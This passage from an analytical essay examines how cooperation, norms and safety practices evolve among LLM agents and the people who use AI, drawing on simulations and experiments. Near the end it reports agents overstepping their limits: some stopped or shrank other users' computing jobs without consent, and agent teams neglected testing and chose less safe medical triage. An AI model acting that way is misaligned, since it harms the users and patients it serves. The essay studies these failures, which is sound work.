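Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% or more in the three runs that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but we would expect one if generosity benefits an agent only when enough others are generous too. Two firms with the same model and the same rules could then develop opposite norms because of small differences at the start. This would be useful for the proposal, because selection between groups requires groups with different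 norms.

The models in that study are now old, and the main follow-up on newer ones uses a different game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied their procedure to four later models. Each run starts with twelve agents, four with each attitude. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces a random agent. This repeats until only one attitude remains. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, the cooperative attitude won more often than either of the others, and the aggressive one never won more than 27% of the time. But when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong by accident, aggression took over in 52% to 77%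 of runs, roughly the two-thirds expected by chance.

GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas its predecessor GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the donor game. But GPT-5.4 Mini is also the model whose Selfish strategies took over the groups of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or selection method explains such conflicting results. The number of players per game seems at least as likely a cause. With one basic prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies for the two-player prisoner's dilemma almost never cooperate, and they earn less than half of what its cooperative strategies earn, because a partner who meets a defector can stop cooperating. In an anonymous group of 64, members can't single out the defector, so they can only withdraw cooperation from everybody.

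GPT-4o shows a similar contrast. Its agents grew stingier in the donor game, but they kept cooperating in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*. There, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in various networks, and cooperation lasted through 100 generations of copied and mutated prompts. Its stability depended on the shape of the network and on whether the prompts were in English, French or Hindi. Selection also consistently favoured cooperation in the simulated hunter-gatherer world of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025). Cooperation can therefore survive unrestrained copying, and it seems to do so when agents can direct their cooperation at those who return it.

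Differences between developers are also large. Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer best predicted how cooperative it was, but the pattern was unstable across model generations. In *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the prisoner's dilemma study with four Chinese models and found that they differed more from one another than Chinese models as a whole differed from Western ones.

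Zúñiga Bolívar also used a single model to turn all four models' strategies into code. In the earlier work each model had converted its own, so a model that seemed uncooperative might only have been bad at programming. The cooperative attitude came out ahead in 6 of 12 cases with this converter and in 9 with a different one. Small differences between models in this literature therefore deserve some suspicion, though the choice of converter could hardly explain a gap as large as the one between 65% and 4%.

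### Selection or biased rewriting

A rise in cooperation over the generations may not be due to selection. Agents rewrite what they inherit, and their changes may tend in one direction. This effect belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term.

Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Even a small difference can add up over generations. Suppose selection has no effect because the survivors are no more generous than the agents that drop out, but the six newcomers always give four percentage points more than the survivors. The average donation then rises by two points per generation, or 18 points by the tenth. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, so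 selection may have contributed. But Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak and say they can't rule out that the newcomers' greater generosity explains the rise.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish the two. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompts (standing instructions). Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 per answer. In one market, it pays a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so it must be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the other, it pays no fines but is charged 1 unit for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it writes. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it. To write the new agent's prompt, the same model is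 told to vary the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model has information about what the market pays for.

A third, neutral condition has no money. Each round, two random agents disappear, and new agents replace them, using rewritten copies of other random agents' prompts. Any trend in this condition must come from the rewriting or from chance.

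| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fines wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Market that charges for tokens | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

Without selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half of the 57-point rise in the market that fined mistakes. The 29-point rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs after correction for multiple tests. Anyone who had run only the market that fined mistakes would probably have credited selection with the whole improvement. But subtracting all 29 points would understate selection's effect, because the neutral condition replaced agents almost three times as often, which gave the rewriting more chances to shift the prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that selection explains the rise in accuracy in the market that fined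 mistakes, but they don't claim that it explains the rise in token use there. They also conclude that selection explains both changes in the market that charged for tokens.

The collapse in accuracy is the clearest case because selection overcame drift in the opposite direction. Accuracy fell even though wrong answers earned no more than right ones. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so a market that charges for tokens selects against written working and lowers accuracy as a result. Surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of ten runs, the entire final population descended from one founding agent.

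A norm could disappear from a firm in the same way. An instruction to check how busy the data service is before sending a request uses tokens and doesn't raise an agent's count of finished tasks. If the operators keep copying the prompts that get tasks done with the fewest tokens, the instruction may be gone after a few rounds of rewriting, even though nobody objected to it.

If every firm uses the same model to revise its agents' instructions, the model's rewriting bias pushes all firms in the same direction. This can make cooperation more common, but it doesn't create the differences required for selection between groups. A designer might still want to use the bias. In the example with two groups of 100, a 5% loss in transmission was enough to turn a gain in cooperation into a decline, so a model that leans slightly towards cooperative wording could offset a fair amount of selection for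 selfishness until the supplier changed the model.

### What the simulations leave out

These populations contain no people. A formula for copying represents the 512 users, and Willis and colleagues note that it omits brand loyalty, switching costs and everything users care about apart from payoff. They present their results as a guide to where such a population tends to end up, not as a forecast of how soon a real one would get there. The simulation's anonymous agents also have no way to complain to one another, as an employee could if a colleague's agent flooded the data service and stalled their work.

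The groups also form at random, play 20 rounds and dissolve, so no group can build up its own norms or pass them on to newcomers. The poor results in groups of 64 are therefore evidence of what happens without group boundaries and institutions, but they don't count against the idea that lasting groups with different norms could do better.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examines how models judge people who help or refuse to help others, and calculates how much cooperation would follow if a population adopted those judgments. In most model families, newer models are less likely to judge people only by whether they helped, and their judgments would support more cooperation. The models also judged people differently depending on their gender and apparent cultural background, so their judgments would be a poor basis for a workplace reputation system.

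People and models may also respond differently to the same incentives. In the original human version of the game that Huynh and colleagues used, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk of catastrophe was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models contributed about the same at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and the money could achieve nothing. Several correctly identified which choice paid better on average but still contributed the same amount as before. This cooperation looks more like a habit than a response to the group's situation.

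A habit that works among identical agents can fail when one member of the group behaves differently. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target because each paid exactly its share. When a Qwen agent that usually skipped the last payment replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. An employee in the Qwen agent's place could deliberately cause the same failures.

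## Strong group boundaries and the choice of how to use AI

According to the fourth premise, designers can shift the balance of selection towards the group. The most direct way to try this is to change whom people learn from. Zhong and colleagues apply this idea to the choice many employees now make daily about how much of their work to hand over to AI.

In complement use, a person asks AI for suggestions and guidance but still produces most of the result. In substitute use, the person gives minimal input and the AI produces most of the output. An employee who drafts a report and asks a chatbot to criticise it is using AI as a complement. A colleague who asks the chatbot for the whole report and corrects a few sentences is using it as a substitute.

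Zhong and colleagues argue that substitute use gives individuals better results in the short run, while complement use helps the group in the long run because it keeps people's work more varied. If they are right, people who choose complement use are cooperating by giving up short-term individual gains to benefit the group, even if they don't think of it that way.

### Copying the best member

Their model extends one from Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), which tries to explain how the people of Tasmania lost valuable skills over about 8,000 years. In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the group. Most fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake. The next generation then copies the best of them.

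The learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The learning error *α* is the distance between the skill of the person they copy and the most common result. The dispersion *β* measures how widely the results spread. If *N* people copy the same person, their results relative to that person's skill are, on average,

average learner: −*α* + 0.577*β*

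best learner: −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where 0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second line determines how fast the group advances, because the next generation copies the best learner.

AI reduces both numbers. It helps people produce competent work, which lowers the error, but it also makes their work more alike, which lowers the dispersion. In one set of values from the paper, complement use cuts the error by 20% and the dispersion by 5%, while substitute use cuts both by 50%. As an illustration, take groups of 333 learners with an error of 5 and a dispersion of 1 before anyone uses AI:

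| | Error | Dispersion | Average learner, relative to the person copied | Best learner, relative to the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 1 | 4.42 below | 1.39 above |
| Complement use | 4 | 0.95 | 3.45 below | 2.07 above |
| Substitute use | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.21 below | 0.69 above |

The average substitute user ends up 1.24 ahead of the average complement user. But a group of substitute users advances only a third as fast as a group of complement users, and half as fast as a group without AI. If the substitute and complement groups start at the same level, the complement group has the higher average from the second generation on. In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues with different settings, overtaking took 18 generations.

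When both kinds of user belong to one group, the substitute users benefit from the variety that the complement users supply. If the 333 learners are split evenly, the best complement user ends about 1.4 above the person copied, and the best substitute user about 0.35 above. Everyone in the next generation then copies that complement user, and the average substitute user is again 1.24 ahead of the average complement user. Variety is a shared benefit, much like an employee's restraint in using the data service.

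### When variety is worth its price

Write *D*α for the share by which AI cuts the error and *D*β for the share by which it cuts the dispersion, with C for complement and S for substitute use. If substitute use cuts the error more, a complement group advances faster than a substitute group when

(*D*βS − *D*βC) / (*D*αS − *D*αC) > *α* / (*β*(0.577 + ln *N*))

The left side is the ratio of the extra variety lost through substitute use to the extra accuracy gained. In the illustration, the left side is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.78.

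Zhong and colleagues write that a larger population leaves more room for substitute use because it can withstand losing more variety. Their inequality implies that it leaves less room, because a larger *N* makes the right side smaller and the condition easier to meet. Variety is worth more in a large group because the best of many varied attempts is likely to be very good.

With the numbers in the illustration, substitute use is better for any group of fewer than 16 learners, although skills decline in such groups however they use AI. To make progress, a group needs at least 38 learners if it uses AI as a complement and 84 if it uses AI as a substitute. A firm with a handful of employees therefore can't count on the long-run advantage of complement use if its employees learn only from each other.

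Skills that are harder to copy also favour substitute use. If the error before AI is 10 instead of 5, the right side rises to 1.57 and the substitute group's skills decline slightly more slowly than the other group's. Zhong and colleagues find the same pattern and give advanced mathematics as an example. Their warning about substitute use is therefore strongest for work that people can learn fairly reliably and vary freely.

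### How a boundary protects complement use

People in the model also copy each other's way of using AI through payoff-biased imitation. In the illustration, an average complement user who observes an average substitute user switches to substitute use with probability 0.78, based on the formula from the opening section with δ = 1.

To add selection between groups, Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned skills only within their own group, but they could copy a way of using AI from anyone they met. The group boundary, *G*₁, is the probability that a person they met belonged to their own group. At *G*₁ = 0.85, complement use became dominant across the groups. In the same simulation without group structure, substitute use became dominant instead.

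The boundary gives the complement group time to build up its skills, until outsiders who meet its members want to copy them. It does this by reducing contact with substitute users. Suppose everyone in one of three equal groups is a substitute user and nobody in the other two is. Without a boundary, a third of all meetings are with a substitute user. For members of the other two groups, a boundary reduces that share to 7.5% at *G*₁ = 0.85 and to 2.5% at 0.95.

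A boundary gives much less protection once substitute use has entered the group. Substitute users do better on average than the complement users in their group, and they mostly meet those complement users. Complement use therefore has to spread and produce benefits before too many substitute users arrive.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the boundary over 100 runs. Complement use spread through the whole population only when *G*₁ was above about 0.9. At lower values it sometimes became more common by chance, but substitute use later replaced it. They tested only a few values, the highest being 0.9 and 0.99, so the threshold is approximate. Complement use could also spread in a population of ten groups.

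The threshold of 0.9 doesn't directly contradict the success at 0.85, because the simulations used different reductions in error and dispersion:

| | Complement use cuts error and dispersion by | Substitute use cuts error and dispersion by |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 20% and 5% | 50% and 50% |
| Three-group run at *G*₁ = 0.85 | 20% and 40% | 20% and 50% |
| Runs that varied the boundary | 20% and 50% | 30% and 75% |

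The values printed for the three-group run are odd because both uses cut the error equally, which leaves substitute use with no extra accuracy to make up for the variety it loses. With an error of 5 and a dispersion of 1, the average complement user would end 3.65 below the person copied and the average substitute user 3.71 below. Complement use would then be better for the individual as well as the group, so there would be no social dilemma, and it would be hard to explain why substitute use won without group structure. The paper may contain a misprint, but the runs that varied the boundary are the safer guide, and they indicate that a stronger boundary is needed.

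In both sets of simulations, even complement use cuts dispersion by a larger percentage than it cuts error. By the model's formula, this slows any group that was making progress without AI. In groups of 333 with an error of 5 and a dispersion of 1, the complement use from the last row would turn an advance of 1.39 per generation into a decline of 0.81. Complement use spreads anyway because it helps the average individual. So selection between groups favoured the less harmful way of using AI in these runs, although not using AI at all would have been best for the group.

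### Whether AI narrows variety in this way

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support, as does the older model it extends. Critics of the older model have also asked how much its results depend on the Gumbel distribution, whose long tail makes outstanding learners fairly common. If results in the illustration instead follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the complement group still advances faster, but its lead per generation shrinks from 1.37 to about 0.44.

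There is good evidence that AI can make people's work more alike. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which participants invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Every idea produced without AI was unique, while 94% of those produced with ChatGPT had overlapping concepts, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study, each person's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were more alike with ChatGPT.

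In both studies, however, people worked separately, while the model describes people who build on each other's work. Experiments that include such copying are more encouraging. When people and AI models took turns in the same chain, the mixed groups outperformed groups of only people or only AI, and kept more variety than the AI-only groups. In another experiment, three AI agents in the first generation introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only one in 600 people found alone, and it persisted through four later generations made up entirely of people. The model of Zhong and colleagues can't produce this result, because its AI changes how well people copy each other but makes no discoveries of its own.

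The book market also fits the model poorly, because in the model AI raises average quality and never increases the number of attempts. Youngblood and colleagues cite research that found books written with AI assistance made up more than half of new releases in 2025. New releases on Amazon roughly tripled and their average quality fell, but the estimated value to readers rose by about 7% because there were more moderately good books to choose from.

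More attempts could make up for the lost variety. In the illustration, the substitute group would keep pace with the complement group if it made about 16 times as many attempts per generation, or if it completed three generations in the time the other group took for one. Zhong and colleagues mention that AI might speed up learning in this way. Either seems quite possible for work that AI agents can draft and test overnight.

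### Whether complement use is costly for the individual

A boundary is needed only if complement use puts individuals at a disadvantage. The best available data on how people use AI come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic classifies conversations as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no input, and as augmented if the user and the AI collaborate. These categories correspond roughly to substitute and complement use.

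Anthropic (2026) found that 52% of conversations on its chat service were augmented and 45% automated in November 2025, whereas automated use had been more common in its previous report. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the augmented share had risen slightly further by February 2026. At least in chat, people were not moving steadily towards substitute use, whereas in the model they do when there are no boundaries.

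But people also change how they work when they change tools. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares how people wrote blog posts or articles in two kinds of product. The median conversation in its chat and office products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which is built for longer tasks that the AI carries out on its own, the median session had a single human prompt. Substitute use can therefore spread because people adopt a new product, even if they never compare results with anyone.

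The same reports give mixed evidence on who benefits. People who had used Claude for at least six months collaborated with it more and delegated less, and their conversations were about four percentage points more likely to succeed after adjusting for the task and other factors. However, Claude judged whether the conversations succeeded, and people who get poor results may stop using it, which would make the remaining users look better. In a survey linked to usage data for about 9,700 people, those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They reported learning from AI at about the same rate as others, though people can lose skills without noticing.

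If the experienced users succeed because they collaborate, complement use could spread by ordinary imitation, and firms would need no special boundary. If the heavy delegators are right about their prospects, firms may have to reward complement use or make it easier, for example by choosing different tools. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that whether AI automates or collaborates in a given application depends on its design as well as the user's choice. A firm could give its analysts a tool that criticises drafts but doesn't write them. This would affect behaviour without waiting for more successful groups to emerge, though employees could still use a different chatbot on their phones.

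### What isolation costs

Zhong and colleagues conclude that a robust approach to alignment "preserves organizational boundaries and promotes model diversity", and they recommend training specialised models on more varied data. Their simulations support only the advice about boundaries, because everyone in them who uses AI in a given way gets the same reductions in error and dispersion, whichever model they use. The case for model diversity needs other support, such as the loss of variation between groups that share a supplier. In an experiment where people and AI passed on stories, Youngblood and colleagues also report some benefit from combining different AI models in one network.

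Experiments with people suggest that some separation helps. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked 144 students to find a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients. The students worked in groups of six, and the best treatments required two intermediate discoveries, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* None of the participants who could always see everyone else's solutions in their group found the most complex treatments. In groups where people saw only their own subset's solutions, 58% succeeded, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016).

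The history of Go supports this too. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found that after the Second World War, openings were most diverse when players belonged to many small communities. They became less diverse as players gathered in fewer, larger groups. That decline began before superhuman Go programs existed, so keeping AI out would not have prevented it.

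Too much separation is also harmful. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, simulated populations in which every invention opened two new paths and complex inventions were harder to copy accurately. A single connected population explored too few paths. Many isolated groups explored more, but each had too few learners to maintain complex skills. Progress was fastest at an intermediate level of separation. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* reports that in several other extensions of Henrich's model, increasing movement between groups helped innovation more than increasing group size. It also warns that restricting the flow of information can leave some parts of a network worse off than others.

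Zhong and colleagues don't model these drawbacks. In their simulations, skills never cross even a weak boundary, so a stronger one can't deprive a group of useful discoveries. In a real firm, a visitor who demonstrates a better method often also shows how they used AI to find it, and it would be difficult to let in the method while keeping out that way of using AI.

If group boundaries let discoveries through, however, substitute groups could copy the best results of complement groups and catch up without maintaining any variety themselves, just as substitute users do within a mixed group. Complement groups would then lose the lead that is supposed to make others imitate them. To help complement use spread, discoveries would have to stay inside a group long enough to give it a visible advantage, then reach other groups before they fell too far behind.

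A boundary of 0.9 would also be hard to achieve. Employees would have to pick up their ways of using AI from colleagues nine times out of ten, but they hear about AI from friends, former workplaces and the companies that sell it, too. And an employee can discover substitute use alone, by pasting a task into a chatbot. Strong boundaries can also cause hostility between groups.

A large company could take the less drastic step of separating its teams for a few months, letting each develop its own way of using AI, and then having them compare results and exchange methods. The teams would have to be fairly large, and the comparison would have to come late enough for the benefits of variety to show. After only one month, the company might well pick the team that had handed the most work to AI.

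## Designed norms, sanctions and roles

A boundary changes whom people copy but leaves selfish behaviour inside the group as advantageous as before. Rules can reduce that advantage. In the earlier example of two groups with 60% and 40% cooperators, defectors did better than cooperators by 1 in each group, and the overall share of cooperators fell from 50% to 48.3%. If every defector is fined 1, cooperators and defectors in the same group do equally well, and the share rises to 50.4%. The fine removes selection within groups, so a small difference between them is enough to raise the overall share, even though the groups differ no more than before.

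This calculation assumes that the fine exists and that somebody collects it. Even if a rule makes people cooperate while it is in force, selection may not spread the rule or keep it once a group has it. Few experiments with AI agents address whether it would.

### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom found communities that managed shared forests, pastures, fisheries and groundwater well by themselves, although most economists had thought that only private ownership or outside regulation could prevent overuse. The communities that lasted tended to share eight features. The table applies these features to the firm with the noon rule.

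| Principle | What it could mean in the firm |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of who may use the data service, and how many requests it can handle |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The cut-off moves if the busy hours change |
| Collective choice | The people who live under the rule can change it |
| Monitoring | Whoever watches the queue answers to the other members |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence earns a warning, a later one a day at the back of the queue |
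| Quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts | A colleague decides the same day who sent what |
| Recognition by outside authorities | Head office lets the team make its own rule |
| Nested layers | The team's rule fits within a limit for the whole company |

In *Multilevel cultural evolution*, Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) interpret the list in terms of multilevel selection. The first principle defines the group. The next five coordinate its members and suppress self-serving behaviour, much as a body suppresses cancer cells, so that selection acts mainly through competition between groups. The last two apply the same ideas to relations between groups.

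They expect almost any group with a common purpose to benefit from the principles, and cite a survey in which people described their workplace and one other group they knew well. Groups that followed the principles more closely performed better, and workplaces fell short on all eight, most of all in giving people a say in decisions. But the same people reported on both, and anyone who likes a group may rate it highly on everything. The survey also can't show that the principles spread because groups that had them did better.

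### When a sanction makes cooperation pay

Harré shows how graduated sanctions work in a prisoner's dilemma where payoffs are years in prison, so lower is better. A player who defects gets λ*k* extra years, where *k* is the player's number of defections so far and λ sets the severity.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 year | 3 years |
| You defect | 0 + λ*k* years | 2 + λ*k* years |

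Defecting saves one year whatever the other player does but adds a penalty of λ*k* years, so cooperating is better once λ*k* is greater than 1. With λ = 0.4, the first defection carries no penalty, the second adds 0.4 years, the third 0.8 and the fourth 1.2. A player therefore gains from the first three defections, saving 1.8 years in total, but would lose from a fourth.

Harré expects forward-looking agents, AI systems in particular, to avoid even the early offences because penalties build up. In this game they wouldn't, unless the other player retaliates, because the count doesn't hurt a player who stops after the third defection. Each defection adds two years to the other player's sentence, so those three add six. A group may accept this harm in order to forgive honest mistakes.

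The drawback is much greater if the count of defections can return to zero. An operator whose agent has defected three times could reset the count by replacing the agent with a fresh copy, which is the loophole Törnberg identified in reputation systems. Harré suggests letting old offences fade over time, but a patient agent could then reset its count by waiting. Offences by AI agents should probably count against their operator.

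The effect of a sanction also depends on how often offences are detected. If the monitor catches only half of them, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect on average. In the firm, where a member gains 0.5 by grabbing, the penalty would have to exceed 1.

### Who pays for punishment

In Harré's game the penalty is automatic, but in a real group somebody has to watch the queue, confront the offender and put up with the resentment. A member who follows the noon rule but leaves enforcement to others gets the same benefit for less effort. Game theorists call such members second-order free riders, and if everyone becomes one, the rule lapses.

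Enforcing a behaviour can demand far less of people than the behaviour itself, so Wilson and colleagues argue that enforcement can evolve where cooperation without it could not. Suppose that helping to enforce the noon rule lowers a member's payoff by 0.1, and that everyone's payoff rises by up to 1, in proportion to how many members help. Enforcement then spreads if *F*, the share of the variation in it that lies between firms, is greater than *c*/*b*, which is 0.1. Restraint without enforcement needed an *F* above 0.5. Even randomly formed firms of four would meet the lower threshold, since their *F* averages 0.25, but random groups of 64 would not, with an *F* of about 0.016. The figure of 0.1 is also optimistic for a new rule, because enforcers have the most work when many people still break it.

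Punishing members who fail to punish cheats raises the same problem again, because someone has to do that punishing too, but the problem is smaller if such failures are rare. It also requires good information, because a member who refuses to help a known cheat looks like a cheat to anyone who doesn't know what the cheat did.

Alternatively, the offender can compensate the victim, who then has a reason to pursue the case. The group can also assign enforcement to a paid official or to software, so that the whole organisation pays for it. Counting requests with software costs almost nothing, so this option is more attractive for AI agents than it was for fishing villages, although somebody may still have to judge whether a burst of requests was justified.

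### Which rules work, and for which models

*CoopEval* tests several of these answers on language models. The benchmark covers six models and four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and instructs every model to maximise its own points. Besides playing repeatedly with the same partner, the models could rely on three kinds of arrangement:

- With reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees the new partner's record. In one version it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
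- With a mediator, players can hand over their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
- With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A contract could make a lone defector pay the cooperator 2. Each player would then earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves and voted on which to use.

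The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation that started with equal numbers of all six models and in which those with above-average payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
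| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation with earlier partners' records | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did worst. Fuller records, which should expose second-order free riders, didn't help, although the difference between the two versions is small compared with the uncertainty. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A firm that relied on its AI agents to reward each other's good behaviour would be using the weakest of these arrangements.

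The results for selection, in the last column, are encouraging. Without a rule, copying the model with the highest payoff eliminates what little cooperation there is, but with a mediator, a contract or repeated play, it removes the models that use the arrangement badly. GPT-4o loses in both cases, because it is too cooperative among defectors when there is no rule and often fails to delegate when there is a mediator.

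But selection in this simulation acts on the models, while the rule stays fixed. No group can abolish its mediator, and running a mediator or enforcing a contract takes no resources. The benchmark's theory also allows for failure, since under every arrangement there is still a stable outcome in which everyone defects and refuses to sign. So the result is evidence that a good rule can make selfish selection useful, but not that selection would produce the rule.

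### Groups that vote on their own norms

The agents in the fishing simulations by Gupta and colleagues have to maintain their own rule. Ten agents share a lake whose stock regrows, and each needs a fixed amount of fish per round to survive. Each round, they vote on a norm, choose how hard to fish, and can pay to fine another agent. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

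Some groups developed elaborate rules. In one group, DeepSeek-R1 agents began by voting for full effort, had cut it to 0.6 by round 10, and ended with a narrow permitted range, penalties, and support for two struggling members. Where fish grew back quickly, some groups that started with altruistic instructions restrained their fishing so much that they starved, which illustrates Ostrom's principle that rules should fit local conditions.

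Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the system for three models to find out what helped groups survive. Groups with neither the vote nor information about their peers' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups with only the information lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups with only the vote lasted 27.1. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds for groups with both, so learning from successful peers seems to have made groups that already had a vote fail sooner. The vote alone worked especially well for groups that started with selfish instructions, which lasted 38.2 rounds. It did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted only 16.7 rounds.

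Within a single lake, the most successful agent at any moment may be the one that is overfishing, so learning from success can undermine an agreed norm. These simulations contain no other group with a better norm for the agents to copy. Voting selects norms by what the members want rather than by the results the norms produce.

The simulations also don't settle who bears the burden of punishing. In a version with simple programmed agents, fines made the stock last longer, and cooperation collapsed once the experimenters removed the fines. But those agents lost nothing by punishing, so leaving it to others gave them no advantage.

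### Giving somebody the job

Groups can also fail when nobody is selfish. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model, with a shared task and no conflicting goals. In one task, each team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test data, so each team had to choose a compromise.

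Teams usually chose a less safe compromise than a single agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How safely a model behaves alone, or in a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how safely its teams will behave.

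Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing removed 84% of the gap. The explanation fits the news task less well.

They then tried various remedies. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average across the models. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they didn't test more. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. A group chat helped some models, but not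 consistently. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

That last result resembles second-order free riding, though the agents had nothing to gain by holding back. When everyone is responsible for checking, each can assume that someone else has done it. A single watcher with recognised authority is an example of what Smaldino calls a group-level trait.

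A firm may not keep its safety lead, because the safety goal conflicts with the budget. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so a program that meets the budget can treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of the 100 have sepsis, such a program misses at least half of the cases. Meeting the safety goal costs at least $1,445 per patient. If operators copy whichever team saves the most money, they will copy teams without an effective safety lead. Srinivasan and colleagues did not let teams compete, so their experiment tests only whether the role works once someone has assigned it.

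### One agent for each person, or one for everybody

In the firm, each AI agent serves a different employee, so the agents' goals conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses 77 scenarios of this kind to compare teams in which each user has their own agent with a single coordinator that serves all the users.

In one set of scenarios, which closely resembles the firm's problem, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible value without messages and 30% when they could message each other, compared with 64% for a coordinator. Many agents in large teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

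Adding a team lead that had no jobs of its own helped at every team size, even if it could only give advice. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. But a lead doesn't always help. In another environment, where personal assistants made a shared food order or booking, agents often completed the order before they had read a message with another user's request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5 and let only a lead check out, 47% succeeded, about the same as when they reran them unchanged. With a technical block on checking out with unread messages, 73% succeeded.

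Written instructions were enough in a simulated clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. Without them, the agents mostly had the information they needed but offered patients something less than a same-day appointment. Telling every agent to book the patient that day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A rule seems to help when it addresses the particular way a group fails, so a designer has to identify that failure first.

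A coordinator avoids conflicts between agents by replacing them with one agent. The coordinator resembles the mediator in *CoopEval*, except that users can't decline to delegate. Employees may accept this for a shared calendar, but competing firms are unlikely to let one agent see all their plans.

These experiments don't include selection either, but if companies kept the teams with the highest scores, they might well end up with agents that override other agents' users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs in which this happened usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario.

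### Learning which norms a group has

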